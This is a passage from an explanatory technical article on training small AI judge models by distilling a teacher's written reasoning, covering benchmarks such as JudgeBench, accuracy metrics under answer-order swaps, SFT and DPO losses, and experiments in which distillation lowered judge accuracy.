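# Training AI judges on a teacher model's written reasoning, and when this makes them worse

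## What a trained judge does and how its accuracy is measured

An AI judge is a language model that assesses other models' answers. It reads a question and one or more answers, then writes its reasoning, followed by a verdict such as "A is better". Developers use judges to rank models, pick the best of several sampled answers, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Human graders can do this too, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes on difficult proofs and long programs.

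Any capable chat model can act as a judge if prompted to. Many teams nevertheless train a smaller model for the job, usually by distillation, in which the smaller model (the student) learns to imitate judgments written by a stronger one (the teacher). Xu, Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) found in *J4R* that distillation made a 7-billion-parameter judge less accurate on hard reasoning questions, while reinforcement learning on the judge's own judgments made it more accurate. How much this finding matters depends partly on what "accurate" means for a judge.

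### From prompt to verdict

In the pairwise format, a judge receives a question x and two answers, y₁ and y₂. A template turns these into a prompt that presents one answer as A and the other as B. The judge outputs a critique c and a verdict j, which is either A or B. A script then searches this output for the verdict and compares it with the known label.

One of Xu and colleagues' test pairs shows the whole route. The question comes from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and asks for the sum of all whole-number bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In ordinary notation these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Both answers arrive at b = 7(k − 1)/(9 − k) and try values of k one by one. Answer A finds b = 21 at k = 7, stops there, and gives 21. Answer B goes on to k = 8, finds b = 49, and gives 70. (B is right. Since 9b + 7 =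 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56, and the only divisors of 56 above 16 are 28 and 56.)

The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, look for mistakes, ignore order, length and formatting, and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. J4R-CJ-7B, the judge that Xu and colleagues trained, wrote that A had wrongly taken 21 as the only valid base while B had found both, and it chose B. Its explanation does not recompute 49. A judge given both answers can compare them and check the one line where B lists a base that A lacks, which is much easier than working out from A alone that k = 8 is missing.

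A pointwise judge sees a single answer and either scores it, say from 1 to 5, or marks it pass or fail. Scoring sixteen answers takes sixteen judgments, whereas comparing every pair takes 120. But Xu and colleagues argue that judging is harder without a second answer to anchor the assessment, and they cite research in which people also found ranking easier than scoring.

Small changes to the prompt can change a judge's score. In *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o scored 50.86 when asked only for a label. It scored 56.57 with the Arena-Hard prompt, which asks the model to solve the problem itself and compare the two answers with its own solution before deciding. Some older trained judges, such as JudgeLM, give their scores before their explanations, so the explanation cannot inform the verdict.

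### Reward models, and why anyone trains a small judge

A reward model does a similar job but outputs only a number for each answer, and the answer with the higher number is preferred. It cannot explain its choice, but it usually scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers hardly matters. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), swapping the two answers changed a reward model's preference on 0.19% of items, compared with 21.9% for a generative judge, which writes text.

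The main reason to use a small judge is cost. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of 1,000 judgments at about $12 for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, and $0.39 for the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini. A team pays this again for every new version of the model it is testing. Cost also depends on how much the judge writes, because one judgment takes roughly 2MT operations, where M is the judge's number of parameters and T is the number of tokens (word fragments) it writes. Xu and colleagues' 7B judge wrote 270 tokens on average. RM-R1, a 32B judge with long reasoning, wrote 1,792, so each of its judgments took about thirty times as much computation.

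Even a small judge can be slow if it has to generate text. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two sources of reward in otherwise identical training runs. An 8B generative judge used 24.98 hours of judging time, while a 1.7B probe, which scores answers without generating text, used 2.33 hours. Training with the probe also produced the better final model.

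Writing out its reasoning lets a judge explain its verdict, and probably also helps it in cases where the verdict has to be worked out. Li and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial model that returns label probabilities and no text. JEV and GPT-6 Astra each scored 92.5% on ordinary preference pairs, but on logic puzzles JEV scored 68.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two models surely differ in more than their use of reasoning.

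### How researchers build hard test pairs

Testing a judge requires pairs of answers where the better one is known. Chat-preference benchmarks rely largely on people's preferences to decide this. The best known is RewardBench, which gathers older data on chat, safety and reasoning. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Tan and colleagues object that crowdworkers under time pressure cannot reliably check code or mathematics, and may favour longer or more plausible-sounding answers.

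JudgeBench draws on college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contest problems, all with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, an automatic grader marked the responses, and the benchmark kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong response. Of 1,400 exam questions, 347 qualified. A second check by GPT-4o-mini removed responses that had failed on format alone, such as one that correctly chose option I but wrote "IIIIi" instead of the required "IIIII". The final benchmark has 350 pairs of one right and one wrong response, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

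This procedure is based on the idea that a model which solves a problem only some of the time will also struggle to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The results support this fairly well. GPT-4o solved 54.57% of the questions and judged 56.57% of the pairs correctly, although mathematics was easier to judge than to solve and code was easier to solve than to judge. Because one model wrote both answers, style and length provide little clue to which is correct (right and wrong responses average 562 and 561 tokens). The drawback is a bias against the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on pairs built from its own responses.

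Xu and colleagues applied the same procedure to a wider range of questions. Their ReasoningJudgeBench has 1,483 pairs: 598 on multi-step reasoning, 260 on mathematics, 300 on specialist subjects, and 325 on what they call everyday reasoning, such as cause and effect or common sense. They sampled 20 responses per question and paired the correct and incorrect ones closest in length. In both benchmarks, the label depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the right answer through a bad argument still counts as the better one.

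RM-Bench and PPE also recur in this literature. RM-Bench presents right and wrong answers in three styles each, so the wrong answer is sometimes written more elaborately than the right one. PPE is a collection, and papers use different parts of it. Xu and colleagues use three sets of roughly 2,500 pairs with checkable answers in programming, mathematics and science, while Qian and colleagues use 16,038 multilingual preference pairs, so their PPE scores are not comparable.

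RewardBench no longer separates judges very well. In Li and colleagues' comparison from autumn 2026, fifteen language-model judges scored between 87.5 and 94.3 on RewardBench, but between 64.0 and 93.1 on JudgeBench. An 8B reward model from Skywork scored 94.0 on RewardBench and 71.1 on JudgeBench.

### What counts as a correct judgment

Many judges lean towards whichever answer comes first, or second. The standard remedy is to run each pair twice with the order swapped. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. Positional consistency is the share on which it prefers the same answer in both orders, whether or not that answer is the right one. The floor for each measure depends on how a judge fails:

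| A judge that... | Average accuracy over both orders | Consistent accuracy | Positional consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| always says "A" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| picks an answer at random, then sticks to it | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Let c be the share of pairs judged right both times, w the share judged wrong both times, and s the share on which the verdict flips, so that c + w + s = 1. Consistent accuracy is c, positional consistency is c + w, and average accuracy is c + s/2.

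Qian and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in both orders on 46.94% of JudgeBench pairs and was consistent on 68.87%, so it changed its answer on the other 31.13% when the order was swapped. Counting each of those pairs as half right gives an average accuracy of about 62.5%, close to the plain accuracy of 63.06% that they report. Requiring a correct answer in both orders therefore lowers the model's score by about 16 points on the same pairs.

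The same calculation shows that some 2025 results that look like guessing are better than chance. CompassJudger-7B, the judge that Xu and colleagues started from, had a consistent accuracy of 49.14% on JudgeBench and a positional consistency of 68.86%. If every output contained a verdict, its average accuracy was about 65%.

In the JudgeBench paper, Tan and colleagues put the random baseline at 50% and describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing. But under their own rule, a pair counts as wrong when the verdicts from the two answer orders conflict, so independent guessing scores 25%. (For judges that may declare a tie, a tie in one order and the right answer in the other counts as correct.) The 50% baseline fits only a guesser that always picks the same answer in both orders. Several trained judges that the paper places below chance, such as Auto-J at 36.57%, scored above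 the 25% expected from independent guessing, and JudgeLM-7B, at 25.14%, roughly matched it. Mistral-7B, when asked for only a label, came close to the judge that always says "A", picking the first answer in 624 of 700 runs and scoring 7.43%.

This rule favors reward models. One that assigned numbers at random would score about 50%, because its preference does not change with the order of the answers. Tan and colleagues stress that Skywork's 8B reward model scored 62.29, while its base model, prompted as a judge, scored 40.86. But the reward model is 12 points above its chance level of 50, and the base model is 16 points above its chance level of about 25, so the 21-point gap exaggerates how much better the reward model is at telling right answers from wrong ones.

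### Judgments without a readable verdict

A judge can also lose points by failing to finish or by answering in the wrong format. One version of Prometheus 2, an early distilled judge, gave no usable verdict in 246 of its 700 JudgeBench runs; its outputs included "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". Such failures reduce accuracy more when the judge is scored in both orders, because both runs have to succeed. If a share f of runs fails at random, a consistent accuracy of c falls to c(1 − f)². With one failure in ten, 60% becomes 48.6%.

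Xu and colleagues flag two judges with systematic format problems. One of them, RM-R1-Distill-7B, scored 16.29 on JudgeBench, well below chance, so the score is a poor measure of its ability to compare answers. Li and colleagues count invalid outputs as errors, while Qian and colleagues report "parsed accuracy", which presumably leaves them out.

Judges that reason at length can also reach their output limit before giving a verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, October 2026) describes a judge with 26 billion parameters trained by the Indian company Gnani.AI. It scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, but 83.7 with its output capped at 4,096 tokens, because some judgments never reached the verdict. This happened even though its training had penalised an unreadable verdict more heavily than any wrong one.

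A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the evaluation code and the prompt. CompassJudger-7B has a published JudgeBench score of 46.00, but Xu and colleagues got 34.43 with the benchmark's own scripts, 45.71 with their own implementation, and 49.14 with their own prompt. These scores differ by almost fifteen points, though the model was the same. Sampling error adds a margin of about five points either way for a score near 50% on 350 pairs. Small differences between papers therefore mean very little, and it is much safer to compare results within one paper, on the same pairs with the same prompt.

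### Where scores stand at the end of 2026

| Judge | JudgeBench score | Scoring | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 56.57 | both orders | Tan and colleagues |
| CompassJudger-7B | 49.14 | both orders | Xu and colleagues |
| J4R-CJ-7B | 56.86 | both orders | Xu and colleagues |
| o1 | 83.71 | both orders | Xu and colleagues |
| JudgePanel, 14B | 67.98 | both orders, 620 pairs | Qian and colleagues |
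| Qwen3 32B, reasoning mode off | 66.9 | one order | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 93.1 | one order | Li and colleagues |
| Gnani.AI's judge, 26B | 88.3 | not stated | Raj and colleagues |

The second-to-last column matters as much as the scores. Li and colleagues' headline figures come from showing each pair once, in a random order, so guessing would score 50%. Rearranging the sum above gives c = 2a − 1 + w, where a is average accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's 93.1% therefore implies a consistent accuracy of at least 86%, if it does about as well with the order reversed. That seems a fair assumption, since its accuracy differed by less than a percentage point depending on whether the better answer came first or second.

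Gnani.AI's figure is harder to compare with the others because Raj and colleagues used a smaller subset of JudgeBench, do not say whether the judge had to be right in both orders for a pair to count, and have not released the judge. The judge is probably strong, since it scored 90.8 on RM-Bench and a judge nine times its size scored 87.3. JudgePanel's 67.98 comes from a larger set of 620 pairs, evidently the original 350 plus the 270 that Tan and colleagues built from Claude's responses.

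The 7B judges of 2025, with consistent accuracies of around 50%, were thus weak by the standards of late 2026. Even in 2025, o1 led CompassJudger-7B by almost 35 points in the same table of results. Experiments on them can show whether one way of training a small judge beats another, but the judges' scores are a poor guide to how well AI can judge today.

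## How teacher judgments are turned into training data and training signals

Most small judges from 2024 and early 2025 were trained using versions of one method. Developers collect pairs of answers and label the better answer in each. A teacher model judges every pair, often several times, and a script compares its verdicts with the labels. The developers can then train the student to reproduce the judgments that ended in a correct verdict, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Alternatively, they can take a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same pair and train the student to favour the correct one, which is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

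The script compares only verdicts. In most versions of the recipe, nobody checks the reasoning, even though it makes up nearly all of the text the student learns from.

### Where the labels come from

Labels can come from people, from other models or from an answer key. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a family of judges called SFR-Judge on a combination of 22 existing datasets, 17 of them with human annotations. Xu and colleagues relied on answer keys. They had three open models answer logic and mathematics questions repeatedly, then paired right answers with wrong ones, as in JudgeBench. This produced about 10,000 pairs.

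In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) derived their labels from scores. They began with 20,000 instructions, each with five answers scored from 1 to 5, and paired these answers in all ten possible ways. This produced 200,000 pairs but added no new instructions.

Carelessly collected training pairs can reveal which answer is better through features other than quality. If the better answer is usually longer, for example, a student can learn to pick the longer one. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, therefore made the better answer the longer one in half of the pairs for their judge, RISE-Judge. They assembled some of their mathematics answers from a dataset of separate solution steps and took others from ordinary written solutions. They drew the correct answers equally from both sources, so that an answer's source would not indicate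 whether it was correct.

Such datasets mostly lack reasoning. For *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) gathered about two million candidate examples and found that most contained a result with no explanation. (Xu and colleagues later used the 7B CompassJudger-1 judge as a starting point.) Paying people to write explanations is expensive, so developers use a teacher model instead.

### Asking the teacher for its reasoning

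Some developers hide the label from the teacher. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 judgments per prompt from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with enough randomness that the model could reach different verdicts on the same pair. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders, and used the pair for SFT only if GPT-4o chose the better answer both times.

Other methods fix the verdict before a model writes the reasoning. Kim and colleagues used the scores to identify the better of two answers, then asked GPT-4 to describe what the answers had in common and how they differed. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a technical report from the company Atla, describes prompting a model to argue for the correct verdict and, separately, for an incorrect one, to create a DPO pair.

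This approach wastes no data, because every labelled pair yields a judgment with the right verdict. But the teacher no longer has to work out which answer is better. When a teacher judges without seeing the label, the script can discard judgments with the wrong verdict, which removes at least some of the bad reasoning. That check can't filter out bad reasoning if the teacher is given the verdict in advance, because its verdict will always match the label.

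Atla also found critiques that did not match their verdicts. This happened in 23.7% of the judgments written for an incorrect verdict, presumably because the model had gone back to favouring the better answer, and in 0.8% of those written for a correct one. Atla used a prompted model to find and remove the mismatches from the correct judgments, and the finished judge contradicted itself in about 0.1% of 3,000 test judgments. This check only tests whether a critique supports its verdict, so it can miss a bad argument for the right verdict.

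Many of the public judgments in Cao and colleagues' collection came from ChatGPT, an older teacher, so they had the stronger Qwen2.5-72B judge the same cases again. They also generated critiques for data that had only labels, especially in mathematics and reasoning, which added about 500,000 examples.

Judgments from one dataset also tend to share a format, which Cao and colleagues blame for most trained judges' poor performance on unfamiliar tasks. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the judging instructions at random, changing the criteria in a quarter of cases and asking for JSON or some other output format in about 15%. Their model, RISE-Judge, then scored about the same on RewardBench with an English prompt as with two Chinese ones.

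### Correct verdicts with unsound reasoning

In the earlier AIME question about number bases, answer A found only b = 21 and answer B found both 21 and 49. A teacher might choose B because it "tries more values and is therefore more thorough". The verdict is correct, so the judgment would go into the training set even though the teacher never checked whether 49 works. On another pair, the same argument would favour a long wrong answer over a short correct one.

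When there are only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, so judgments based on guesses can often pass a check for the correct verdict. Suppose a teacher can work out the better answer for a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest, writing plausible reasoning either way. It is right on k + (1 − k)/2 of the pairs, and (1 − k)/(1 + k) of its correct judgments are lucky guesses. If k is 40%, the teacher is right 70% of the time, and 43% of the judgments that pass the check are lucky guesses. If k is 80%, only 11% are. The check therefore works well on easy chat data and badly on hard reasoning data, where good examples matter most for training the student.

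The calculation simplifies by treating each pair as either decided or guessed. In practice, a teacher may find a real error but misjudge how much it matters, or make a mistake that doesn't affect the verdict. The calculation still gives an idea of how little a developer can infer about the reasoning from a correct verdict.

How much Yu and colleagues' stricter rule helps depends on how the teacher guesses. If the teacher makes a fresh guess each time, it picks the correct answer in both orders on a quarter of the undecided pairs, and the share of lucky guesses in the data falls from 43% to 27%. If it always says "A" when unsure, it is never correct in both orders, so none of its guesses stay in the data. But some teachers have a consistent bias, such as favoring confident prose, that leads them to pick the same answer in either order. If that answer is correct half the time, the share stays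 at 43%.

Wang and colleagues did not check whether their teacher's reasoning agreed with its verdicts, and they argue that this did no harm. They cite a test in which GPT-4 split each critique into simple statements and checked them. SFR-Judge-8B scored 83.0% for factual accuracy, about the same as critiques written by people (83.2%), and the 70B version scored 93.1%. This is good evidence against widespread made-up claims, but weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound, because a true statement such as "B tries more values" can still be a bad reason for a verdict.

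They also told SFR-Judge-8B to give its verdict without writing any reasoning, and its average accuracy on seven pairwise benchmarks fell only from 80.97% to 80.05%. Those benchmarks mostly cover chat, summaries and instruction following, and the judge could evidently reach nearly all of its correct verdicts on them without written reasoning. The reasoning mattered more when the judge gave scores from 1 to 5, where removing it lowered the correlation with reference scores from 0.68 to 0.58. Neither result covers hard mathematics or code, where a verdict is more likely to depend on working through the problem.

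*CompassJudger-2* (2025), which describes the successor to Cao and colleagues' judges, lists hallucinations in its synthesised training data as an open problem.

### Pairs that yield no contrast

DPO needs a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same pair. If the teacher judges a pair correctly with probability p, the chance that 20 independent samples include both kinds is 1 − p²⁰ − (1 − p)²⁰. This chance is almost 100% when p is 0.5, but 64% when p is 0.95 and 18% when p is 0.99. It is also 18% when p is 0.01, because the teacher then rarely produces a correct judgment.

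A developer who trains only on contrasting judgments thus loses the pairs that the teacher always judges correctly and those it always judges incorrectly. The correct judgments can still be used for SFT, but for the pairs the teacher always gets wrong, the developer has a correct label and no judgment that reaches it. Xu and colleagues reused pairs with unanimous judgments as verdict-only examples, which need no reasoning from the teacher.

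This selection makes the guessing problem worse. The teacher that can tell which answer is better on 40% of pairs would judge those pairs correctly all 20 times, leaving no incorrect judgments to contrast with the correct ones. Every DPO pair would therefore come from the 60% on which it guesses. The student would still learn from true labels, but the reasoning it learned to prefer would be no better than the reasoning it learned to avoid. A real teacher is more mixed. On many pairs it will be right, for example, 14 times out of 20 because it noticed an error those 14 times and missed it the other six. DPO works as intended on such pairs, but nobody seems to have measured how common they are.

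Yu and colleagues handle the difficult pairs differently. They first train the student on GPT-4o's correct judgments. The trained student then writes six judgments for each pair that GPT-4o failed to judge correctly in both orders, and its correct judgments are matched with its incorrect ones. RISE-Judge's DPO data therefore contains no GPT-4o judgments. The published version describes this as sorting the data by difficulty.

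With this design, many of the difficult pairs may have wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and GPT-4o correctly picks the better answer in both orders on 85% of pairs. Whenever it is right about a mislabelled pair, the script counts its correct answer as a failure and sends the pair on to the DPO stage. About a quarter of the pairs there would then have wrong labels, five times the rate in the original data. Yu and colleagues' mathematics labels probably have fewer errors than this, but chat preference labels may well have more.

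### Balancing labels and answer order

If "A" is the correct verdict in 70% of the training examples, the student will learn to favour "A". Developers usually prevent this by using equal numbers of examples for each label. Kim and colleagues used 100,000 pairs for each verdict and 20,000 examples for each score from 1 to 5.

Filtering can bring the imbalance back even if the answers are shuffled before the teacher sees them. Suppose the better answer comes first in exactly half of 1,000 pairs, and the teacher decides 400 pairs and says "A" on the other 600. The script keeps the 400 decided judgments, which are split evenly, and the 300 guesses that happen to be right, leaving 500 "A" judgments and 200 "B" judgments. The developer can discard 300 of the "A" judgments at random, but most of those that remain will still be guesses, while all of the "B" judgments will be sound. A student could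 then learn to associate weak arguments with "A". Judging every pair in both orders avoids the problem but requires twice as many judgments.

Wang and colleagues balanced the labels after filtering. Cao and colleagues also balanced subjects. They had a model assign each question to a category, then sampled more from the small categories and less from the large ones.

The main designs compare as follows:

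| Judge | Teacher | Training examples | How the verdict was settled | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100,000 scored answers and 200,000 pairs | Existing scores | SFT of two models, then merging |
| CompassJudger-1, Cao and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-72B | About 900,000 | Existing labels and new teacher verdicts | SFT |
| SFR-Judge, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 680,000 preference pairs | Teacher's verdict, checked against the label | DPO with an SFT term |
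| RISE-Judge-32B, Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20,000 for SFT and 20,000 for DPO | Teacher's verdict, checked in both orders | SFT, then DPO on the student's own judgments |

Kim and colleagues built Prometheus 2 with an unusual merging method. They trained one copy of the model to score single answers and another to compare pairs, then combined the two copies' parameters. The simplest variant takes a weighted average. The merged model did better than one trained on both kinds of data together.

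RISE-Judge used far less training data than the others but still scored 92.7 on RewardBench, matching SFR-Judge-70B, which is more than twice its size. Yu and colleagues found that doubling the DPO data from 20,000 to 40,000 examples made no clear difference. So the amount of data probably doesn't limit these judges, at least on RewardBench.

### What SFT rewards

SFT trains the student to predict the teacher's judgment one token at a time. For a prompt x and a judgment made of tokens o₁ to o_T, the loss is

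L_SFT = −Σₜ log π(oₜ | x, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the student assigns to the next token, given the prompt and everything before it in the judgment. Training lowers this sum, and so raises the probability of the teacher's text. Some implementations divide by T, which changes the scale but not the relative weight of the tokens.

Every token has the same weight in the loss. In a judgment of 270 tokens, the average length for J4R-CJ-7B, a one-token verdict is one of the 270 terms in the sum. If the student gives each reasoning token a typical probability of 0.6 and the correct verdict a probability of 0.5, the reasoning contributes about 137 to the loss and the verdict contributes 0.69, or about half a percent of the total.

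In practice the verdict probably counts for even less, because the teacher has usually identified the wrong answer by then, making the verdict easy to predict. The teacher makes the decision earlier, perhaps at the word "however" or at the claim that a step fails, and SFT gives those tokens no special weight either. A student can greatly reduce its loss by learning the teacher's headings and stock phrases before it gets any better at finding errors.

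Yu and colleagues accept this and treat SFT as a stage for learning style. On one mathematics problem from RewardBench, a model trained only with their SFT stage wrote a detailed step-by-step analysis of each answer and then chose the wrong one. The model also trained with DPO found the error. One example can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a student can learn to write what looks like careful checking without learning to check carefully.

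A simple remedy is to add examples that contain no reasoning, so their loss is computed only on the verdict. Wang and colleagues made 15% of their data this way, deleting the critiques and changing the prompt to ask only for a verdict. Without these examples, average pairwise accuracy fell from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though the judges wrote out their reasoning during the test. Atla made 30% of its training pairs verdict-only.

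Too many such examples cause a different failure. Cao and colleagues varied the share of reward-model data, which has labels and no critiques:

| Share of reward-model data | RewardBench | JudgerBench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81.0 | 63.3 |
| 50% | 82.3 | 66.5 |
| 66% | 83.1 | 69.7 |
| 75% | 83.3 | 61.2 |
| 83% | 83.4 | 43.8 |

The judge's score kept rising on RewardBench, which only requires choosing between two answers. But its score fell sharply on JudgerBench, the paper's own benchmark, when it was trained on too few critiques, because JudgerBench also tests critiques and specific output formats. A developer who tested only on RewardBench would have missed the drop.

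If nobody needs an explanation, a developer can leave out the reasoning. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) trains a judge to decide whether an AI agent completed its task. The judge answers with one word, SUCCESS or FAIL, and the SFT loss covers only that token. This removes the dilution and any risk of copying bad reasoning, but the judge can't reason through a hard case before answering.

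### What DPO rewards

SFT never shows the student a bad judgment. DPO compares a correct judgment o⁺ with an incorrect one o⁻, and measures how far the student has moved on each since training began. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, provides the baseline:

r(o) = log π(o | x) − log π_ref(o | x)

L_DPO = −log σ(β[r(o⁺) − r(o⁻)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The quantity r is positive if a judgment has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The loss falls as r(o⁺) − r(o⁻) grows.

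At the start, the student and the reference model are identical, so both values of r are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. With β = 0.1, the value used for RISE-Judge, a gap of 10 between them lowers the loss to −log σ(1) = 0.313. A gap of 10 means the correct judgment has become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the incorrect one. These are probabilities of whole texts, so over 270 tokens the change is less than 4% per token.

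The constant β controls how large the gap must get before the loss levels off. With β = 0.01, the student needs a gap of 100 to reach the same loss, so it can move much further from its starting point. Wang and colleagues tried different values of β when they trained SFR-Judge-8B further to judge answers based on supplied documents. The lowest, 0.01, gave the best result on that task, 55.6%, with little loss of general accuracy.

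The DPO loss depends on the difference between two judgments' log-probabilities, so training concentrates on the places where the judgments diverge. If they share their first 50 tokens, those tokens add the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancel out. In a pair of verdict-only examples, only the choice between "A" and "B" remains. In longer judgments, the loss compares all of the differing text, including differences in wording unrelated to why one verdict was right.

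The same feature has a drawback, which these cases show for β = 0.1:

| Change in log-probability of the correct judgment | Change for the incorrect judgment | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +6 | −4 | 10 | 0.313 |
| −5 | −15 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the last row, the correct judgment is about 148 times less likely than at the start. The loss is still as low as in the row above because the incorrect judgment's probability has fallen even further. This can easily happen when the two judgments use similar language, since an update that makes one less likely tends to affect the other. The lost probability shifts to other text, which may be worse than either judgment.

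Developers therefore often add an SFT term on the correct judgment, with a weight α:

L = L_DPO + α · L_SFT(o⁺)

Yu and colleagues set α to 0.2. In the last row of the table, the SFT term would add 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 to the loss, more than the 0.38 that the DPO term takes off, so this route would no longer lower the total loss. At the first training step, the SFT term pushes up the probability of the correct judgment four times as strongly as the DPO term does.

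Wang and colleagues use the same combination, but their formula divides the SFT term by the combined length of the prompt and the judgment. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a judgment of 270, a fall of 5 would add only 0.004. Taken literally, this formula makes their SFT term a very weak safeguard, while Yu and colleagues' version is close to SFT with a DPO correction. Papers that report "DPO with an SFT term" can therefore describe quite different training.

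### Who writes the two halves of a pair

If a strong model writes all the correct judgments and a weak one writes all the incorrect ones, the student can lower its DPO loss by learning to write like the strong model. *FairJudge* (2026) has this risk because its preferred judgments come from a stronger teacher and its rejected ones come from the judge in training or a weaker model. Its DPO objective raises the student's preference for "teacher-consistent" judgments, which are correct only as often as the teacher is.

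Wang and colleagues tested the effect early in their project. They took correct judgments from Llama-3.1-70B and incorrect ones from either the same model or Llama-3.1-8B. The student's average pairwise accuracy was 78.8% when the 70B model wrote both and 77.6% when the 8B model wrote the incorrect ones. Positional consistency differed more, at 85.9% and 80.7%. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a strong model's errors are harder to distinguish from correct judgments. Differences in style between the two models would have the same effect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, it makes sense to take both judgments from one model.

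Their remaining 15% of preference pairs reverse the task. The student sees a judgment and has to reconstruct the answers it describes. The original answers are the preferred text, and an 8B model's attempt is the rejected one. Leaving out this task lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.6 points and slightly improved scoring.

### SFT and DPO compared

Three of the groups above compared judges trained with only one method against judges trained with both. Atla published its comparison in a company blog post, Andrei's *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator*, in October 2024, a month after the first version of Wang and colleagues' paper.

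| Source | Measure | Untrained model | SFT only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 8B | Average accuracy on seven pairwise benchmarks | 71.3 | 73.2 | not reported | 80.9 |
| Yu and colleagues, 32B | RewardBench accuracy | 87.0 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Andrei, 8B | Average correlation with reference scores | not reported | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

In each case the combination did best. In the two accuracy comparisons, SFT on its own added little.

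Wang and colleagues' result is the strongest of the three because it covers seven benchmarks and starts from the same model each time. SFT gained 1.9 points and the full recipe gained 9.6. However, they ran every pairwise benchmark except RewardBench in both orders and reported the better of the two runs, which is much more lenient than consistent accuracy and hides some positional bias. SFT was nearly enough for learning to score on a five-point scale, where it raised the correlation with reference scores from 0.55 to 0.66, compared with 0.68 for the full recipe.

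Yu and colleagues' figures are harder to interpret. The untrained model in the table is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions. The DPO-only version starts from the same model, but the SFT-only version starts from the raw base model, whose score they do not report. SFT may therefore have improved the base model a great deal just to bring it level with the instruction-tuned one. The DPO data also came from harder pairs and, in the full recipe, from the student's own judgments. The five points that DPO added to the SFT model could be due to any of these differences as well as to the loss.

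Andrei's post comes from Atla, a company with a judge to promote, and reports no margins of error, but its most interesting result is a failure. Atla first trained a 70B judge with SFT alone. The judge improved on tasks similar to its training data but did worse than the untrained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on unfamiliar ones. When staff compared critiques from the two models without knowing which was which, they preferred the untrained model's on five of six tasks. Andrei writes that the trained judge's critiques looked very much like its training data.

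In the later 8B comparison, Andrei tracked how likely the judges were to produce good and bad judgments during training. SFT made both more likely, while the combined loss, which the post calls RPO, made good judgments more likely and bad ones less likely. This is consistent with the formulas, because SFT raises the probability of any text that closely resembles the training text, including incorrect judgments in the teacher's style. Even the judge trained with the combined loss scored slightly below the untrained model on one unfamiliar benchmark, BiGGen-Bench.

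Atla trained Selene Mini with the combined loss, but the model's technical report does not repeat the comparison. Selene Mini's average score across three types of task rose from 0.660 to 0.756, with most of the gain on scoring and on pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench. Its score on LFQA, which tests long answers to difficult questions, fell from 0.730 to 0.688.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of chat, summaries and simple reasoning, and those scores don't carry over to harder material. RISE-Judge-32B scored 92.7 on RewardBench but judged only 46.86% of JudgeBench pairs correctly in both answer orders.

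## The experiments in which distillation lowered a judge's accuracy

Xu and colleagues trained a 7B judge on a teacher's judgments of hard reasoning pairs and tested it on two hard benchmarks. After SFT, the judge's consistent accuracy was lower on both. After DPO, it was lower on one and slightly higher on the other. Tan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges that do well on chat but badly on hard reasoning may have seen too few hard examples, because preference datasets rarely contain anything difficult enough to improve a judge's reasoning. If that is the cause, training on a teacher's judgments of hard pairs should help.

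### One judge trained in three ways

The student was CompassJudger-7B, which Cao and colleagues had already trained on about 900,000 examples. The new training questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems, and ReClor, a set of logical reading questions from standardised tests. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B generated the answers in the roughly 10,000 training pairs. ReClor also supplied 289 of the 1,483 pairs in ReasoningJudgeBench. These used different questions from the training pairs, but part of the test still closely resembled the training data.

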